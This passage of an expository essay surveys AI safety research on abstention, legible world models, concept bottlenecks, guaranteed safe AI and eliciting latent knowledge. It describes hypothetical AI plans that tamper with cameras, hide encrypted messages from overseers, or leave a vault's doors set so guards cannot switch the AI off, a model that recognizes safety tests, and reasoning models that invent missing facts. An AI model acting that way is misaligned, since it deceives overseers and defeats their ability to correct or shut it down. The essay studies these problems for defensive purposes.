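Two of the models had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Their rate of correctly declining to answer was 24% lower on average than that of the versions without it, and it was lower even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning training was concentrated. They often invented the missing information. Sometimes they expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. Letting them reason for longer made their answers to solvable problems more accurate but generally made the models decline even less often.

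Kirichenko and colleagues also followed a Llama model through successive stages of training. The stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made it worse at declining. A likely reason is that such rewards give nothing for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is better than declining. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$, the model gains from answering only when its chance of being right is above

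$$p = \frac{c}{1+c}$$

which is 90% for $c = 9$. Developers would have to choose $c$ according to how much damage a wrong answer could do, and include unanswerable questions in training.

Reasoning can also help models abstain. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) reports that models declined more appropriately when prompted to reason step by step and strictly instructed to abstain, though smaller models improved less. Those models reasoned because the prompt asked them to, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues tested models whose training had changed their behaviour. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a careful instruction helped, but doubted that it fixed the underlying weakness. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) presents evidence that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but still fail to decline. If so, part of the problem may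 be easier to fix than it looks, because the models already have the information.

The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. A small language model classified each response as declining or not, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. That check used responses from models without the extra reasoning training, so the classifier's accuracy on the reasoning models is less certain. The benchmark also tests a narrower problem than the failure of a concept. A model that asks for the dog's weight has identified the missing fact, but an agent whose concept of a person no longer fits may not detect any gap.

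### When doing nothing is not safe

All these methods assume that an agent can safely decline. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model, the mentor's action takes effect in the same step as the question, so asking is exactly as safe as having the mentor in control. One of their examples is a human driver who can take over from a self-driving car. A driver might easily need five seconds to look up and understand the situation, and at 110 kilometres an hour the car covers about 150 metres in that time. Until the driver takes over, the car has to keep going, brake or pull over, and stopping in a fast lane might be the worst choice.

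Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into a mathematical form of this problem. Their cautious agent compares the worst cases of its options, but adding a constant to a feature can change which option it chooses, so rewards need a reference point. If the designer sets the value of staying put at zero under every possible reward, the agent moves only if moving is better than staying under all of them. If the designer instead sets the value of driving on at zero, the agent drives on unless stopping is better under all of them. The designer has to choose the default that the agent falls back on when it is most uncertain, because the mathematics doesn't identify a safe one.

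They compared several reference points in Lavaland. The agent did best when it fell back on the kind of path it would have taken in training, rather than on staying where it was. They thought this was because most test maps still allowed such a path, and they expected the best reference point to depend on the situation. A car that encounters a strange object might likewise do better to follow the traffic than to stop.

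Stopping halfway can be worse than either finishing or never starting. Suppose a robot surgeon's operation is worth 10 if it finishes, 0 if it never begins, and −50 if it stops with the patient open and no one able to take over. The robot should begin only if the chance of having to stop is below one in six, so before the first cut it has to estimate how likely it is to meet something it can't classify. KWIK limits the total number of "don't knows" but not when they occur, so the last one could come in the middle of an operation after years without any. The robot can ask in advance about difficulties it foresees, but an unforeseen one could still force it to stop partway.

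There may also be too few people to answer questions, or they may answer too slowly. If 10,000 delivery robots each make 1,000 decisions a day and ask about one in 10,000, they produce 1,000 questions a day. At ten minutes each, answering them is full-time work for about 21 people. The number of questions should fall over time if the robots learn from the answers, though Plaut and colleagues' limits show that this can be slow when situations have many features.

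KWIK treats each reply as the truth, but some questions have no settled answer. People may disagree, for example, about whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. Li and colleagues also give a version for uncertain answers, which estimates how often people would say yes. It needs about 1,060 replies to a single question to get within five percentage points with 99% confidence. Even with that estimate, the designers would still have to decide what the program should do.

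Finally, the person may not understand the plan well enough to judge it. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a program that writes novels for a human to rate. Even if it were less intelligent than the human, the program could copy a novel and disguise the copying well enough that a text search wouldn't find it. Taylor and colleagues also describe a program that draws cats and hides encrypted messages in the pixels, which no overseer without the key, however clever, could distinguish from random noise. One proposal is for the program to produce a report with each action, such as a list of the books a story draws on. But a report on copying wouldn't reveal a hidden message, and it is unclear what kind of report would also cover faults nobody has thought of.

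## World models that humans can read

People can judge an agent's plan only if they understand the terms in which the agent describes it. A legible world model would supply those terms, and legibility comes in degrees. In the weakest form, every variable has a name that people understand, such as "the north door is open". A model can also be legible in its predictions. A weather forecast may come from millions of unlabelled numbers, but anyone can understand "70% chance of rain tomorrow". In the strictest form, a person can follow the reasoning from a plan to its outcome and find a mistake in that reasoning. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a spreadsheet with 50,000 labelled cells has readable variables, but perhaps nobody can follow how it reached its total.

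The case for legibility starts with agents like the diamond maximizer, whose goals can shift or lose their meaning when their world models change. Designers can repair a goal only if they notice that it has changed. Behavioural tests would reveal this only if they happened to include a case where the old and new goals lead to different actions, so designers also need to be able to read the agent's world model.

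People don't have to read all of a world model, as long as they can tell which parts affect the goal. Identifying those parts is hard because side effects can come from any part of the model. The agent also has to plan with the same description that people read, since inspecting a different one would reveal nothing about the agent's plans. The description has to predict well enough for the plans to work, and people need time to read it before the agent acts. If all these conditions hold, people can catch a broken concept before it does damage.

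### Whose beliefs should the agent plan with?

A readable model would also show people where the agent disagrees with them. Abram Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, asked what an AI should do about such disagreements. He supposed that the AI knows a person's utility function $U_H$ exactly. The AI could still evaluate its options using either its own beliefs, $P_{AI}$, or the person's beliefs, $P_H$. It would then choose the action $a$ that maximizes one of these sums:

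$$\sum_s P_{AI}(s \mid e \to a)\,U_H(s) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_s P_H(s \mid e \to a)\,U_H(s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, and $e \to a$ means that the AI responds to its evidence $e$ with action $a$. In the usual approach to learning human values, the AI uses $P_{AI}$. Demski argued for using $P_H$ instead and called the result policy alignment.

Suppose a plan is worth 10 if it works and −20 if it fails. The AI thinks it has a 90% chance of working, so its expected value is 7. People think it has a 20% chance, which makes the expected value −14, and there is no time to find out who is right. An AI that acts on its own beliefs goes ahead, while one that acts on human beliefs doesn't, even if the plan would have worked.

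A commenter argued that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner would object out of ignorance. Demski replied that this depends on the owner's view of the AI. An owner who thinks the AI is reliable about lotteries already wants it to buy tickets when it is confident, but one who has good reason to think it is deluded about lotteries would not want it to act on those beliefs. He gave a similar answer to the worry that human beliefs are poor. People can trust an algorithm more than they trust themselves, and an AI that plans with their beliefs can then use the algorithm's output.

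He also doubted that beliefs and values can be separated at all. Suppose someone ignores all evidence that love isn't real. They may think a world without love is nearly impossible, or they may not care what happens in one. Both explanations predict the same choices. If this is true in general, an AI can't learn a human utility function from choices alone and then combine it with better beliefs.

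The proposal works best when both sides can describe what they disagree about. Human beliefs may not be a useful guide to a possibility that no human has conceived of. Demski acknowledged this, and also that people might be unable to understand a policy written as a computer program. He thought people would have no reason to trust even an AI with perfectly accurate beliefs unless it could explain, in terms they understand, why those beliefs were right.

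Designers could build the agent's world model from human concepts, which makes it easier to read, but the model may leave out things that matter. They could also let the agent learn whatever model predicts best and then translate it into human concepts, but the translation may be wrong.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network with a middle layer of human concepts. To distinguish gulls from terns, for instance, specialists might choose "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape" and label photographs with them. The network estimates whether each concept applies to a photograph, then identifies the bird from those estimates alone. If it misidentifies a bird, a person can see whether it misjudged the shape.

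But the number attached to a concept can carry more information than the concept's name suggests, a problem called leakage. In joint training, the network minimizes its error in predicting the species plus a weighted penalty for the squared errors in its concept estimates. Suppose every bird in a group of photographs has white upperparts, so the correct estimate is 1. The network might output 1.00 for the gulls and 0.97 for the terns. The squared error for the terns is only 0.0009, but a flexible enough final stage can learn to use the difference to tell terns from gulls, while a person who reads 0.97 learns only that the bird has white upperparts.

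An estimate with 1,000 possible values can carry about 10 bits of information, while a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. Rounding every estimate to yes or no would therefore remove most of the capacity for leakage, but it would also discard the network's confidence in each concept.

Incomplete lists of concepts encourage leakage. If the listed concepts don't determine the species, training rewards the network for passing the missing information through them. Some designers instead add a side channel that lets information bypass the bottleneck. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) points out that this can improve accuracy but makes the model harder to interpret. Designers could also complete the list, but they would first need to know that something was missing.

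### Contradictions as a sign of a missing concept

Parisini and colleagues look for missing concepts by finding contradictions among the known ones. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North Pole and the South Pole, measured parallel to the surface. At the equator, both distances are about 10,000 kilometres, and anyone who moves towards one pole moves away from the other. But halfway down from the equator to the Earth's centre, both distances are only about 5,000 kilometres. A traveller who descends gets closer to both poles at once, which makes no sense to someone without the concept of depth on a round Earth.

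Their test compares two named concepts, $r$ and $l$, with a feature $j$ that a program found in the network's internal activity without human labels. The program is a sparse autoencoder, which describes that activity using many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Let $Z_{rl}$ be the similarity between the two named concepts, and let $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ be their similarities to the feature, all on a scale from −1 to 1. The three are frustrated if

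$$\text{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \text{sign}(S_{rj}S_{lj})$$

For example, suppose the feature has a similarity of 0.6 to one concept and 0.5 to the other. We would then expect the two concepts to be similar to each other. If their similarity is instead −0.4, they are frustrated, and the size of the frustration is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Each pair's score is the largest frustration that any feature gives it, and the whole list's score is the average over all pairs.

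The result depends on how similarity between features is measured. Parisini and colleagues train an unrestricted network on the same task and give more weight to differences that change its answer when it is nearly undecided. They average these weights over many inputs because, at a single input, the answer is sensitive to only one direction in the network's activity, and one direction can't produce a contradiction among three features. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, this measure gave higher frustration on the round Earth, while the ordinary angle between features did not distinguish the two.

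They also derived the best accuracy that a classifier can reach using only the named concepts, assuming that everything is linear and normally distributed. In a simple case, there is one named concept and one missing concept, which contribute equally to the answer. The named concept has a variance of 1. The missing one changes by $\rho$ units for each unit of the named one, and also varies independently with a variance of 1. If the labels have no other noise and $\rho$ is above −1, the formula reduces to

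$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(1+\rho)$$

The accuracy is 75% if the omitted and named concepts are unrelated, 81% if $\rho = 0.5$, and 65% if $\rho = -0.5$. An omitted concept therefore lowers accuracy most when it tends to cancel a named one.

In 600 artificial datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that concept bottleneck models made less accurate predictions and concept estimates when the missing concepts were frustrating than when they reinforced the named ones. The unrestricted network did about as well in both cases, so the problem was the list of concepts.

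They then ran two tasks on real data. In the first, a model had to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment opposed each other, while sentiment intensity rose with both. In the second, the model had to distinguish gulls from terns using white upperparts and gull-like shape, with a solid wing pattern as the frustrating concept. In both tasks, adding the third concept reduced the measured frustration between the original two.

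The evidence from real data is weak. The reported p-value was 0.0488 in each task, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also knew the missing concept beforehand and chose it because its correlations formed a contradiction. Their result suggests that the score falls when someone supplies the right concept, but nobody has yet used the score to discover a concept that people didn't already know.

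The list can be incomplete even when the score is low. On the simulated flat Earth, the task was still to decide whether a treasure lay within a certain distance, so its depth mattered. But depth was unrelated to the two polar distances and contradicted neither. A missing concept of this kind can cause errors without causing frustration.

### World models with proofs

Concept bottleneck models usually classify things, whereas a planning agent also has to predict what its actions will do. In 2024, David "davidad" Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. These approaches require a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. The model only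 has to be accurate about what affects the specification, so it can be much simpler than the AI's own understanding.

A proof of this kind depends on the model. Suppose it shows that the chance of a blackout is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the model omits something that could cause a blackout. The overall limit is then about one in 1,000, almost entirely because the model might be wrong. A more rigorous proof wouldn't help, but a readable model might, because engineers could notice the omission.

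The British research agency ARIA pursues this idea in a £59 million programme, described in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which would check the AI's outputs against a world model and a specification.

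The plan has since changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad, then the programme's director, said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialized models, because general models would probably soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

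Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027, and davidad advises it. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, though the existing projects will finish. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

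Software is a good place to start because a program already has an exact description. The American programme HACMS had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained hacking attempts, including on a manned helicopter. But success in cybersecurity would be little evidence that anyone can write an adequate world model of a city, or a specification that captures harm to people.

The programme still intends to model physical systems. Ammann describes a common mathematical language in which specialists could combine different kinds of model, such as differential equations and models of random processes. A specification might then limit the probability of some harm relative to a baseline where the AI does nothing. AI agents would search for the proofs, which are hard to find but much easier to check.

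People would no longer need to check every step of a proof, but they would have to rely on the specification and the assumptions behind it. Ammann's plan therefore includes tools for finding edge cases and hidden assumptions, and a monitor that checks whether new observations still fit the model. An article on autonomous systems from the University of York similarly argues that a system has to detect when visibility or road conditions move beyond the limits its designers assumed. It also has to work out what the change means for safety, which requires more than an accurate prediction of the road ahead.

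### The diamond in the SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts instead with a model that the AI learns for itself. It describes the SmartVault, a building that uses sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. An AI operates the machinery because people don't know how to use it to defeat skilled thieves.

The AI has a predictor that takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search tries many sequences and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond on its pedestal.

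More cameras would make tampering harder, but a stronger search might find a way to fool them too. To predict what the camera will show after the tampering, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed adding a reporter, which reads that computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

People could train the reporter on cases where a weak AI operates the vault and people are sure what happened. But two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, and people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag", the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks which description covers it. The other, the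 human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily with the camera | An obviously false picture | No | No |
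| A thief takes it and tampers skilfully with the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only when there is skilful tampering, and people can't label those cases correctly because the tampering fools them. Including such cases by accident would favour the human simulator. If skilful tampering fooled the people who labelled 100 of 10,000 training examples, the human simulator would match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator would fail to match those 100. The ambiguity between the two reporters is the same kind as the one between strawberries and the events that make someone press a button.

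Training may also favor whichever reporter is easier to learn. If the predictor's concepts are very unlike human ones, translating them could be long and complicated. A predictor that already models people, meanwhile, would contain much of what a human simulator needs. The translation could be short if capable learners tend to arrive at the same concepts as people, as some researchers expect.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal that had a plausible counterexample. They argue that training might produce a human simulator, not that it usually would. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. No known training method meets their standard, but researchers can now read some of the concepts that existing language models use.

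### Reading a language model's own concepts

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied versions of Anthropic's model Claude, mostly Sonnet 4.5. They looked for concepts that the model could put into words, whether or not it did so. At each position in a text, a language model holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, which successive layers update. The researchers measured how a small change in the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and every later position $t'$. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 texts:

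$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The tool that Gurnee and colleagues call the Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's final step. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates a general tendency to output a word from the way one particular text leads to it.

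In one test, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this kind, swaps like this made the answer that matched the new concept the model's first choice 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

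Unlike ARC's reporter, the lens doesn't learn from human labels, so it can't learn to copy the labellers' mistakes. But it identifies concepts by their effect on what the model would output. If a model had learned always to describe a tampered vault as safe, the lens might not reveal what the model represents about the tampering.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. The words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens for a model the researchers had trained to write malicious code. During safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared, suggesting that the model recognized the test. Suppressing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In the malicious-code case, however, the researchers already knew what was wrong with the model, and someone inspecting a new model would not.

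### What lies outside the readable part

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that combine a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. They also measured how the model represents individual concepts, using its average response to prompts such as "Tell me about spiders". Typically only 6–7% of the variance in such a representation was in the J-space.

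The small readable part of a concept, the part in the J-space, influenced the model's answers more than the rest did in these tests, so it would be wrong to conclude that 93% of the model's reasoning is hidden. When the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, swapping the J-space part brought the new item into its five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest. In a set of 90 two-step questions, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken step changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Blocking the change from re-entering the J-space at later layers reduced that 28% to 6%.

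The lens was much less useful for tasks that the model performs automatically. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model text with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The model used the line length in both tasks, but the length was in a form that the lens could read only when the model was asked for it.

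A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. When the model continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared, but replacing it with "French" didn't stop the model from writing Spanish. The same replacement changed its answer when someone asked which language the passage was in. Anthropic says the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, including fluent speech, simple recall and correct grammar.

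An inspector who finds no word like "tamper" therefore has only weak evidence that a model isn't tampering. An agent that had often moved cameras in training might do it as automatically as a language model inserts line breaks, though nobody has tested this.

The method's readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. The basic version covers only words that form a single token in the model's vocabulary, though an extended version covers some longer words and phrases. Extending the vocabulary wouldn't solve the harder problem of concepts that people don't have. If a model discovered nuclei before physicists had thought of them, the method could at best show a mixture of related words, such as "centre" and "heavy".

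In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with an Anthropic researcher before publication, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. This outside scrutiny was useful, but independent replication would be stronger evidence. Others can already examine lens readings from open models.

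### Every part has a name, but nobody understands the plan

Suppose translation gives every variable in the SmartVault's model a correct human name. The vault has 40 devices, including doors, vents and alarms, and the AI can switch each one on or off every minute for 100 minutes. A plan is then a list of 4,000 labelled settings. A guard who spent five seconds on each setting could read the whole list in about five and a half hours and understand every line.

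Suppose the guard also asks where the diamond will be, and the model correctly predicts that it will stay on its pedestal. The plan might still leave the doors and alarms in a combination that prevents anyone from switching the AI off. Each setting would look routine because only the combination is a problem, and 40 devices have about a trillion possible combinations. The model could probably predict whether the guards can still switch off the AI, but someone would have to think of asking.

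Named variables help because they let people state the condition they want. A specification could require that, in every state the plan can reach, a guard can open the control room within one minute. A computer could then check a proof of this, and people could rely on the result without understanding the plan. They would still have no protection against an outcome the specification didn't cover.

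People usually understand large systems through summaries, so the AI might divide its plan into 80 parts and describe each in a sentence. A good engineer's plan often divides naturally into such parts, but a plan found by searching only for good results need not. A summary can also leave out the one effect that matters. If one of the 80 summaries is misleading, an inspector who checks ten at random has a 12.5% chance of checking that one.

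Designers could instead require plans that a person can follow from beginning to end. Christiano and colleagues agreed that not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans would avoid the risk. But they worried that such plans might turn out to be very effective, in which case someone would have a strong incentive to build the systems anyway.

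## Whether knowing where to stop requires knowing human values

Conservative limits appealed to designers partly because nobody can write down everything people care about. The SmartVault's reporter would avoid this problem by answering only factual questions, leaving people to judge each plan by their own values.

In 2022, some researchers argued in response to Christiano and colleagues that this division of labour fails. A system that extends a concept beyond its examples has to stop somewhere, and in their view it can't know where to stop unless it knows what people value. Their argument is only partly formal.

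### How small safe steps could add up

Take a question that has a true answer, yes or no, in every case in some set $C$, and let $T$ be the cases where the answer is yes. The easy set $E$ contains cases that people can answer perfectly and can also recognize as easy. In the SmartVault, it might contain the plans that use only one machine. A reporter's boundary $B$ is the set of cases to which it answers yes. The researchers wanted a boundary with two properties:

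$$B \subseteq T \;\;\text{(conservative)} \qquad\qquad B \not\subseteq E \;\;\text{(helpful)}$$

A conservative boundary never gives a false yes, although it may give a false no. A helpful one gives at least one yes outside the easy set, which is the set of cases people have labelled. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a reporter that always answers no is conservative and one that always answers yes is helpful. A boundary with both properties gives at least one correct yes outside the easy set.

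Their second example was a model that translates Hungarian essays into English. The question is whether an essay is about astrology, and the easy set contains essays written with a child's vocabulary. To translate harder essays well, the model may have to work out their topics. The reporter could then be as simple as "answer yes if neuron 548 was active". The researchers supposed that someone had a method that uses only labels from the easy set and always finds a conservative and helpful reporter if a simple one exists.

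Such a method could build on its own results. If two boundaries contain no false yes, neither does their union, so the new yes answers can join the easy set as labelled examples. The designers then train another predictor, perhaps on different sensors, and look for a reporter that is helpful relative to the larger set. Suppose a vault has 40 devices, people can judge plans that use one device, and each round adds all the plans that use one more. The reporters would cover every plan after 39 rounds.

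The researchers' main claim is about the point where this process has nothing left to add, its fixed point. Suppose a suitable predictor is available at every stage as long as some true yes lies outside the easy set. The process can then stop only when no such case remains, and the final boundary is right about everything in $C$. (In the original claim, the process continues until the easy set contains every case. It would have to stop sooner, because there is no correct yes to find once only noes are left, but the conclusion is the same.)

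They found this hard to believe, since the original labels came from a narrow range of situations. They hoped to prove that no such method exists. They found no proof, but they also didn't show that the process would ever reach its fixed point.

One critic used the Hungarian essays to show how every round could add correct answers without helping with an adult vocabulary. If easy essays also have at most 100,000 characters, the new reporter could learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. The researchers agreed that they might need to require more progress, such as settling a fixed share of the remaining cases each round. At 10% a round, 44 rounds would settle 99% of them. But that is a far stronger guarantee than one new correct yes per round, and there is less reason to think any method could provide it.

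The informal part of the argument is about how people change their concepts. One of the researchers attended a paragliding event whose organizers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organizers classified the visitor without much trouble, but they could have done it in several reasonable ways, and their choice depended on what they wanted the distinction for.

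A system can decide whether the visitor counts as licensed, which makes this choice for the organizers, or it can decline because it has detected that they would want to choose for themselves. The researchers argued that either response requires information about the organizers' goals, and that factual labels don't contain this information.

### A mirrored diamond and a mirrored dog

In another example, a robot surgeon finds a plan that would leave someone's pet dog reversed from left to right, down to its molecules. The dog's heart, lungs and muscles would work as before. But living things build their proteins almost entirely from one of two mirror-image forms of amino acid, and the dog's reversed enzymes would have the wrong shape to digest ordinary food, so it would starve. If the people who labelled the training examples had never heard of molecular handedness, they would see a healthy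 dog, and even an autopsy would show normal organs.

A mirrored diamond is still a diamond, because its crystal structure is its own mirror image. The only visible change would be that any unevenness in the cut is reversed.

| Change | Diamond | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Moved across the room | Unharmed | Unharmed |
| Rotated to face the door | Unharmed | Unharmed |
| Mirrored | Unharmed | Starves |

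Examples could teach a system that position and orientation don't matter. But mirroring, like movement and rotation, doesn't change the distance between any two atoms, so a system that compares objects by those distances will treat the mirrored dog as identical to the original. If the system also tracks handedness, it will flag the mirrored dog, but also any diamond with a slightly uneven cut.

Designers could forbid mirroring altogether, which would rule out some harmless plans for diamonds. They would still need to anticipate other changes that are harmless to diamonds but not to dogs, such as swapping in heavier isotopes. A diamond remains a diamond if its carbon atoms are replaced with carbon-13, but replacing about half the water in a dog's body with heavy water, which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen, would kill the dog.

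The smallest concept that fits the examples would exclude all these changes, including the starving dog. A designer who only wants to avoid false positives can therefore do without human values. But the same concept might also exclude a diamond at an angle that no example showed. Human values are harder to do without when the system must also be useful, because it then has to accept some changes it has never seen.

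The dog example combines ignorance of facts with ignorance of what the owner cares about. A system with a good model of biochemistry could predict that the dog will starve. The researchers acknowledged that an owner could learn this without knowing anything about molecules, by asking whether the dog could still eat. But mirroring would also move a black patch from the dog's left ear to its right. Both effects can be predicted equally well from biochemistry and geometry, but neither science can explain why an owner would mind only the starvation.

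### What repetition can add

The simplest objection to the iteration argument is that no procedure can extract information that the data don't contain. Like the least fitting rule, a reporter that must never give a false yes can accept only the cases that every fitting concept accepts. If two fitting concepts classify a case $x$ differently, the reporter has to answer no. Repeating the process doesn't change this, because each round adds only labels on which all the fitting concepts already agreed. Those labels rule out none of the concepts, so the next reporter has to reject $x$ for the same reason.

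One of the researchers replied that this reasoning would make all learning impossible. Someone who labels pictures of cats and dogs might always have had a different question in mind, yet image classifiers work. Image classifiers do work, but only because training favours some concepts over others. If training effectively excludes strange concepts, the remaining ones may give the same answer in many new cases, and a conservative reporter could accept all of those cases in the first round. Later rounds may involve new sensors, which provide more information about what happened to the diamond but none about what people mean by "diamond".

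Repetition also compounds errors. If each round has an independent 1% chance of introducing a false yes, the chance of completing 100 rounds without one is 37%. The researchers suggested training several reporters on different kinds of sensor data and accepting only cases that all of them accept. This works if the reporters' errors are independent, but a critic pointed out that any number of reporters can share the same error, and a camera, a scale and a microphone would all give normal readings for a mirrored dog.

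Other critics accepted that the process might work for a while and then stop well short of all cases. Many situations are clear even though people can't label them. If a thief swaps the diamond for glass and fakes the camera picture, people only need to find out what happened, not rethink the concept of a diamond. Christiano and colleagues were worried about this kind of case, and fairly weak assumptions might be enough to extend a reporter to such cases but not to mirrored dogs.

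The true concept may also be partial, with no right answer in some cases. Suppose a machine takes the diamond apart atom by atom and puts it back together. There may be no fact about whether it is the same diamond, so the reporter could answer "ambiguous", and a planner could look only for plans where the answer is a clear yes. We can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano by choosing a future in which nothing remotely like a person is near one, without deciding exactly which arrangements of molecules are people. Similarly, a planner can leave chimpanzees unharmed without knowing whether they are persons.

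This is a good answer wherever a clear option exists. But the reporter must still recognize unclear cases, and the mirrored dog looks like a clear yes by every test its owner knows.

A more damaging objection is that the argument changes which cases $C$ includes partway through. At first, $C$ contains only cases in which the question has an objective answer, and the researchers set aside puzzles such as a diamond ground to dust. By the end, they ask how the system could handle deeply unfamiliar cases, where the answer depends on people's goals. The main claim assumes that a suitable predictor is available until the process has covered $C$, so it assumes more as $C$ grows. There is little reason to grant this assumption if $C$ includes cases that depend on values. If $C$ includes only clear cases, the conclusion is that the system can answer clear questions, which isn't absurd.

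This objection greatly weakens the iteration argument, but a system still has to determine where $C$ ends. One critic suggested that it could stop whenever one feature appeared without another that had always accompanied it. In the paragliding data, every licensed pilot was experienced and every unlicensed one was a novice. The foreign pilot breaks this pattern, so the system would decline to classify that pilot. But suppose every novice in the data was named John, Sarah or Kelly. A novice named Peter would also break a pattern, and the system shouldn't stop for him. The critic recognized this difficulty and thought some concepts might simply be more natural than others.

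### Grue emeralds and ugly ducklings

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had found the same difficulty in ordinary reasoning, and he invented the word "grue" to show it in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". The two rules predict different colors for emeralds first examined in 2030 or later.

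The definition of "grue" mentions a date only because it is written in terms of "green" and "blue". Goodman made this point with a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before 2030 and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem to them the artificial word with a date in its definition. A preference for short definitions therefore favours green only in a language that starts with green, just as the choice among the four number rules depended on how many bits it took to write "prime".

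Goodman's own solution was to prefer "entrenched" predicates, meaning those that people have often used in successful predictions. Whether a predicate is entrenched depends on a human community's history, which a machine would have to learn from people.

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), Goodman applied the point to likeness in general. Which suitcases at an airport check-in desk are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. A bystander may group them by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going.

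The physicist Satosi Watanabe expressed this mathematically in the 1960s with his ugly duckling theorem. Two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D, illustrate it. If every way of picking out some, all or none of the three birds counts as a property, there are eight properties. The swans share two of them, the one true of only A and B and the one true of all three birds. Each swan also shares two with the duckling, the one true of only that swan and the duckling and the one true of all three. By this count, the duckling is as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other.

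The same holds for any number of things. Among $n$ distinguishable things, every pair shares $2^{n-2}$ of the $2^n$ properties. So counting the properties that a rotated dog and a mirrored dog each share with the original can't show that mirroring changed the dog more than rotation did. A measure of similarity has to give some properties more weight than others, and logic alone doesn't provide the weights. They might come from people's values, but they might instead come from the way the world works.

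### Concepts that many learners share

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the strongest case that concept boundaries come from the world. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, most of what matters about a physical system from a distance fits into a summary much smaller than a full description. A wide range of learners will find roughly the same summaries, and most human concepts are such summaries. For example, the distant parts of a machine depend on how fast a gear is turning and hardly at all on how its individual atoms vibrate, so anyone predicting the machine with limited memory has a reason to track the speed and ignore the vibrations.

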